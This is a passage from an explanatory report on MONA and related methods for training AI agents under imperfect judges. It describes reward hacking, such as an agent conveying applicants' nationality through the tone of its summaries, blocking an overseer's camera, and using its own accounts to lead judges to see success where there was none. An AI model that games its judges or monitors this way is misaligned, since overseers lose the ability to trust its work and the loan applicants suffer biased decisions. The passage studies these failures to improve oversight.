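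Letting the agent finish in a simulator removes the need for a note. If the simulator were perfect, the agent's incentives would be similar to those in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator gives some protection, because the agent can't learn to exploit features that the simulator lacks. For example, if the copy of the project has no permission settings, the agent can't learn to tamper with them. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a developer could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

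A stronger predictor could approve the halving plan without running it, but the overseer would then have to trust the predictor. A team of programmers could explain why halving works. Traders in a market might bet on the plan only because the agent's plans usually succeed, and they would bet on a successful hack for the same reason.

Farquhar and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which construction best balances safety and creativity. Heath began this work in the box-pushing game with approval learned from examples, but left both kinds of simulated outcome for later.

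### When simulated results brought hacking back

Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of simulated outcome in the loan task. They had a frozen model (one that training does not change) read the summary and decide on the application, instead of having a monitor score the summary. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary.

Because a separate, frozen model makes the decision, the agent can't set up a code with its later self. But the agent learned to convey nationality without a code, through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the tone. The experimenters changed the nationality on an application and confirmed that it still influenced the decisions.

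The simulated outcome had effectively turned a multi-step hack into a single-step one. The optimization horizon was still one step, but the reward from the decision was now part of the summary's own score, so MONA had no later reward to cut off and could not help.

Another analysis suggests that this kind of hack is easy to learn. Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries from the main experiment to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and calculated

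(agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward

A value near zero means the summary works almost as well on an untrained reader as on the agent that wrote it. For the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the value started low and gradually rose to roughly 50%, about the same as for MONA. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the ordinary agent first learned to slant its summaries in a way that already worked on the base model, and only later became better at decoding them itself. The MONA agent reached 50% in a more benign way, by writing neutral summaries and learning to make better decisions from them.

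Checking outcomes can help correct a judge's bias, but the loan experiment shows that it can also reward what the overseer was supposed to prevent if the measure of success is wrong. The check would have raised the score of an unusual but honest summary that led to better decisions. It also raised the scores of slanted summaries, because it measured success by agreement with a biased label.

### A longer optimization horizon

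A developer can also leave the approval alone and let training look several steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. Written so that M = 1 gives MONA, the objective for the first action is

r_I(s₁, a₁) + γ·r_I(s₂, a₂) + … + γ^(M−1)·r_I(s_M, a_M) + r_A(s_M, a_M)

Increasing M to the length of the task turns the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewards within the horizon count almost fully, and those beyond it don't count at all.

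A longer horizon could help the halving plan because the plan's value is easier for the judge to see in later steps. Running half of the tests may look pointless at the start, but after three rounds the agent has narrowed 399 suspects to about 50, and even a sceptical judge might see that a fourth round is worthwhile. With an M of 4, the score for that fourth step also counts toward the first.

The longer horizon can also reduce the effect of a consistent penalty. In an earlier example, three unusual changes each raised the chance of a repair by 10 percentage points, starting from 50%, but a MONA agent made none of them because the judge deducted 0.12 for each. Suppose the task consists of just these three steps and M is 3. Then only the judge's score for the last step counts. The agent makes the first two changes, which gives it a score of 0.70, but skips the third because making it would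 lower the score to 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

The drawback of a larger M is that hacks that earn their reward within M steps become worth learning again. Rewards beyond the horizon can also influence the agent indirectly. When M is 2, training credits the first action with the reward from the second step, but the agent's behaviour in the second step was itself shaped by the reward from the third. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, though they expect it to be more benign than optimising for the later rewards directly.

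They tested different horizons in the box-pushing game, adding approval to the reward at every step within the horizon, not just the last one. With accurate approval, longer horizons led the agent to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but some of the horizons that worked were still short enough to avoid cheating.

The developer can safely extend the horizon further when the hack is more difficult. In a modified game with four partly transparent boxes, Farquhar and colleagues varied whether the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent cheated. On a larger grid, both the intended solution and the hack took longer and so required a longer horizon, but the overall pattern was the same. In a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes,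 so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative estimate.

A follow-up could replace the random noise in these experiments with a fixed deduction for moves that the intended policy rarely makes. This would show whether a longer horizon also compensates for a biased judge.

### Looking ahead and asking a panel

Other remedies are meant to improve the score itself. A good unusual action can score low because there is little evidence for it, because the score assumes someone else will continue, or because the judge is biased. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

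Before giving a score, the overseer can work through the likely next steps without running them. For the halving plan, it would notice that nine rounds are enough because 2⁹ is 512, more than 399. With this better evidence, it needs to rely less on the poor record of unusual plans. Working through the steps corrects a wrong assumption about who will continue the plan only if the overseer considers what the agent would do next, rather than what it would do itself. Farquhar and colleagues would allow studies that take much more time and work, including tournaments and entire research projects, because training can wait for a score even when a deployed agent could not.

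A panel of judges can also provide better evidence, but the benefit depends on how it combines their opinions and how much of their error is shared. In an earlier example, a novel action worth 0.90 scored only 0.60 because the judge gave equal weight to its reading of the proposal and to a prior mean of 0.30. The conventional action scored 0.69. Suppose that score stays fixed, and several equally reliable judges pool their readings of the novel action before applying the prior once. If their errors are independent, two judges are enough to put the novel action ahead, at 0.70. If half of the error variance is common to all the judges, 14 are needed. If three-quarters is common, no panel is large enough.

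The judges have to share what they found, as in the expert debate Lindner suggested for Go. Averaging their finished scores would not help, because each judge has already pulled its score toward the prior and the average stays at 0.60.

Judges built from similar language models probably share many errors, and a panel can't remove a bias that all its members have. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues on ensembles of reward models, which reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it because the models share systematic errors. In Yue and Vance's experiments on factual questions, most of the loss remained even with a majority vote of five judges. Farquhar and colleagues propose these more resource-intensive forms of approval for MONA but did not test them.

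### Letting the agent explain

An explanation can correct the judge's assumption about what the agent will do next. If the agent writes that it will keep halving the set of tests until one is left, the judge might raise its estimate that the agent will follow through from 10% to 80%. The score for the first step would then rise from 0.45 to 0.80.

MONA gives the agent no reason to keep such a promise when making it, because later rewards don't affect the first step. But the judge can read the promise when it scores the later steps. If the judge approves steps that carry out the plan, training makes the agent more likely to keep its promises.

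The agent can also offer evidence that the judge can check, such as the number of rounds needed. This helps when the judge has good reason to be cautious, but it may do little when the judge is biased. A judge that deducts 0.10 from unfamiliar proposals could deduct the same amount from a well-explained one. Explanations could also persuade the judge rather than inform it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's own account of its steps can lead judges to see success where there was none.

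Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain an action before the overseer scores it, but they did not compare training with and without explanations. In the test-writing task, they instructed the agent not to provide any reasoning.

### Separating "I expect this to fail" from "I cannot follow this"

A judge may give a plan a score of 0.4 because it has found a reason the plan will fail, or because it can't work out what the plan would do. Developers could ask the judge to separately report how likely the plan is to succeed and how well it understands the plan.

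Adding the two numbers together would be risky. A bonus for plans that are hard to follow would teach the agent to be obscure, while a penalty would give it another reason to stick to familiar plans. *Multi-Reward Hacking* examines the related question of whether the rule for combining several reward signals can itself push training toward unwanted behaviour.

The second number is more useful for deciding which plans to study further. Suppose that 1,000 proposals score lower than reading the log, and the judge reports that it can't follow 100 of them. The developer could have a panel study only those 100, which is about a tenth of the work of studying them all, and train on the revised scores. The panel would then focus on the cases where too little evidence is most likely to be the problem. Asking the judge who it expects to continue would help identify the cases where that assumption is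 the problem.

Bias could still affect both answers, since a judge might confidently predict failure just because a plan is unfamiliar. A judge can also be wrong about how much it understands, like the overseer who sees nothing odd in a compressed file.

Neither the MONA paper nor Heath's experiments tested split scores. An experimenter could take unusual proposals with the same estimated chance of success and compare those the judge understood with those it didn't. If the proposals it didn't understand succeed more often, the second rating contains useful information that the score leaves out.

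### Correcting the judge between rounds

A developer could also pause training from time to time, run a sample of past proposals in isolated copies of the project, and use the results to correct the judge's scores. The sample would have to include proposals the judge rejected. If unusual proposals that scored 0.60 succeeded 72% of the time, the developer would raise the scores of similar proposals to 0.72 in the next round. Detecting a gap of 12 percentage points takes about 270 attempts in each group, compared with 1,570 for a gap of 5 points.

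Correcting the judge's scores with results from sampled tasks is the most direct remedy for bias. If the agent itself finishes those tasks, the results also correct, at least on average, for a wrong assumption about who will continue the task. The correction doesn't remove justified caution, however. In the example of the biased judge, it would raise the novel action's score from 0.50 to 0.60, but the conventional action would still win with 0.69.

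Retraining the judge on checked results could also bring back the problem from the loan experiment, though more slowly. No action's score would depend on its own result, but the judge would still learn which kinds of action lead to good results. If decisions based on slanted summaries keep matching the biased label, the judge may start to prefer slanted summaries. Adding one fixed correction to the scores of all unusual actions would be safer than retraining the judge on every result, because the agent can't learn from a single number which applicants to describe more negatively. It would also be cruder, since it would raise the scores of unusual hacks as well as those of useful unusual actions.

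The developer would have to repeat the measurement after each round. Once unusual actions score higher, the agent will propose more of them, and the new ones may be worse than those in the earlier sample.

Overseers can learn from results, as Go professionals did after superhuman programs appeared, but there is little direct evidence on whether correcting a judge this way improves training. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents, notes that repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback can reduce over-optimization, with diminishing returns. That method relies on people's ratings, so it only indirectly supports using checked results. Heath trained his best agent with a "calibrated" overseer, but the calibration was a statistical adjustment of a classifier's scores, not corrections between rounds.

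### Scoring against separate requirements

A developer can give the judge a list of specific requirements instead of asking for one overall impression. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Evolution without an Oracle* to improve software, text and charts without an automatic measure of quality. One language model breaks the user's request into requirements that a judge can check separately. Another produces four candidate solutions. The judge marks each requirement as met or not met and suggests improvements. The system keeps the candidates that meet the largest share of requirements and revises them, for up to three rounds.

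On a software benchmark of 55 tasks, the best first attempts met 48.5% of the requirements, and the final versions met 61.9%. The strongest competing system met 39.9%. But the share of tasks solved completely fell over the three rounds from 3.6% (two tasks) to 1.8% (one task), compared with 5.5% (three tasks) for the competitor. These counts are too small to show which system is better at finishing a project, though they do show that a system can meet more requirements without completing more tasks.

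The judge's written suggestions contributed to the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues passed on only the judge's scores in the chart-drawing task, the average result fell from 59.9 to 54.3 out of 100. They did not run the same system with a judge that gave one overall score, so their results don't show how much the separate requirements helped. They also didn't measure whether the solutions were unusual.

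Their judge also had an easier task than an approval judge, because it assessed finished work, such as the chart a program had drawn. An approval judge would have to assess requirements before the work was done. For the halving plan, these might include leaving the original project unchanged, ruling out a substantial share of the possible causes, and finishing within the available time. A judge could check all three from the proposal and a rough estimate of how long each run takes. Its decision would then depend more on evidence and less on a general bias against deleting tests. Proposals could also be required to include the agent's next step, which would address the assumption about who continues the work.

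The benefit depends on who writes the requirements. If a language model writes them and includes "reads the error log first", it builds the conventional approach into the score, and even an unbiased judge would mark down the halving plan. Requirements about results and acceptable harm leave the agent free to choose its method. An experimenter could test whether such requirements help by having the same judge score the same proposals with and without them, then applying the equal-score test to both sets of scores.
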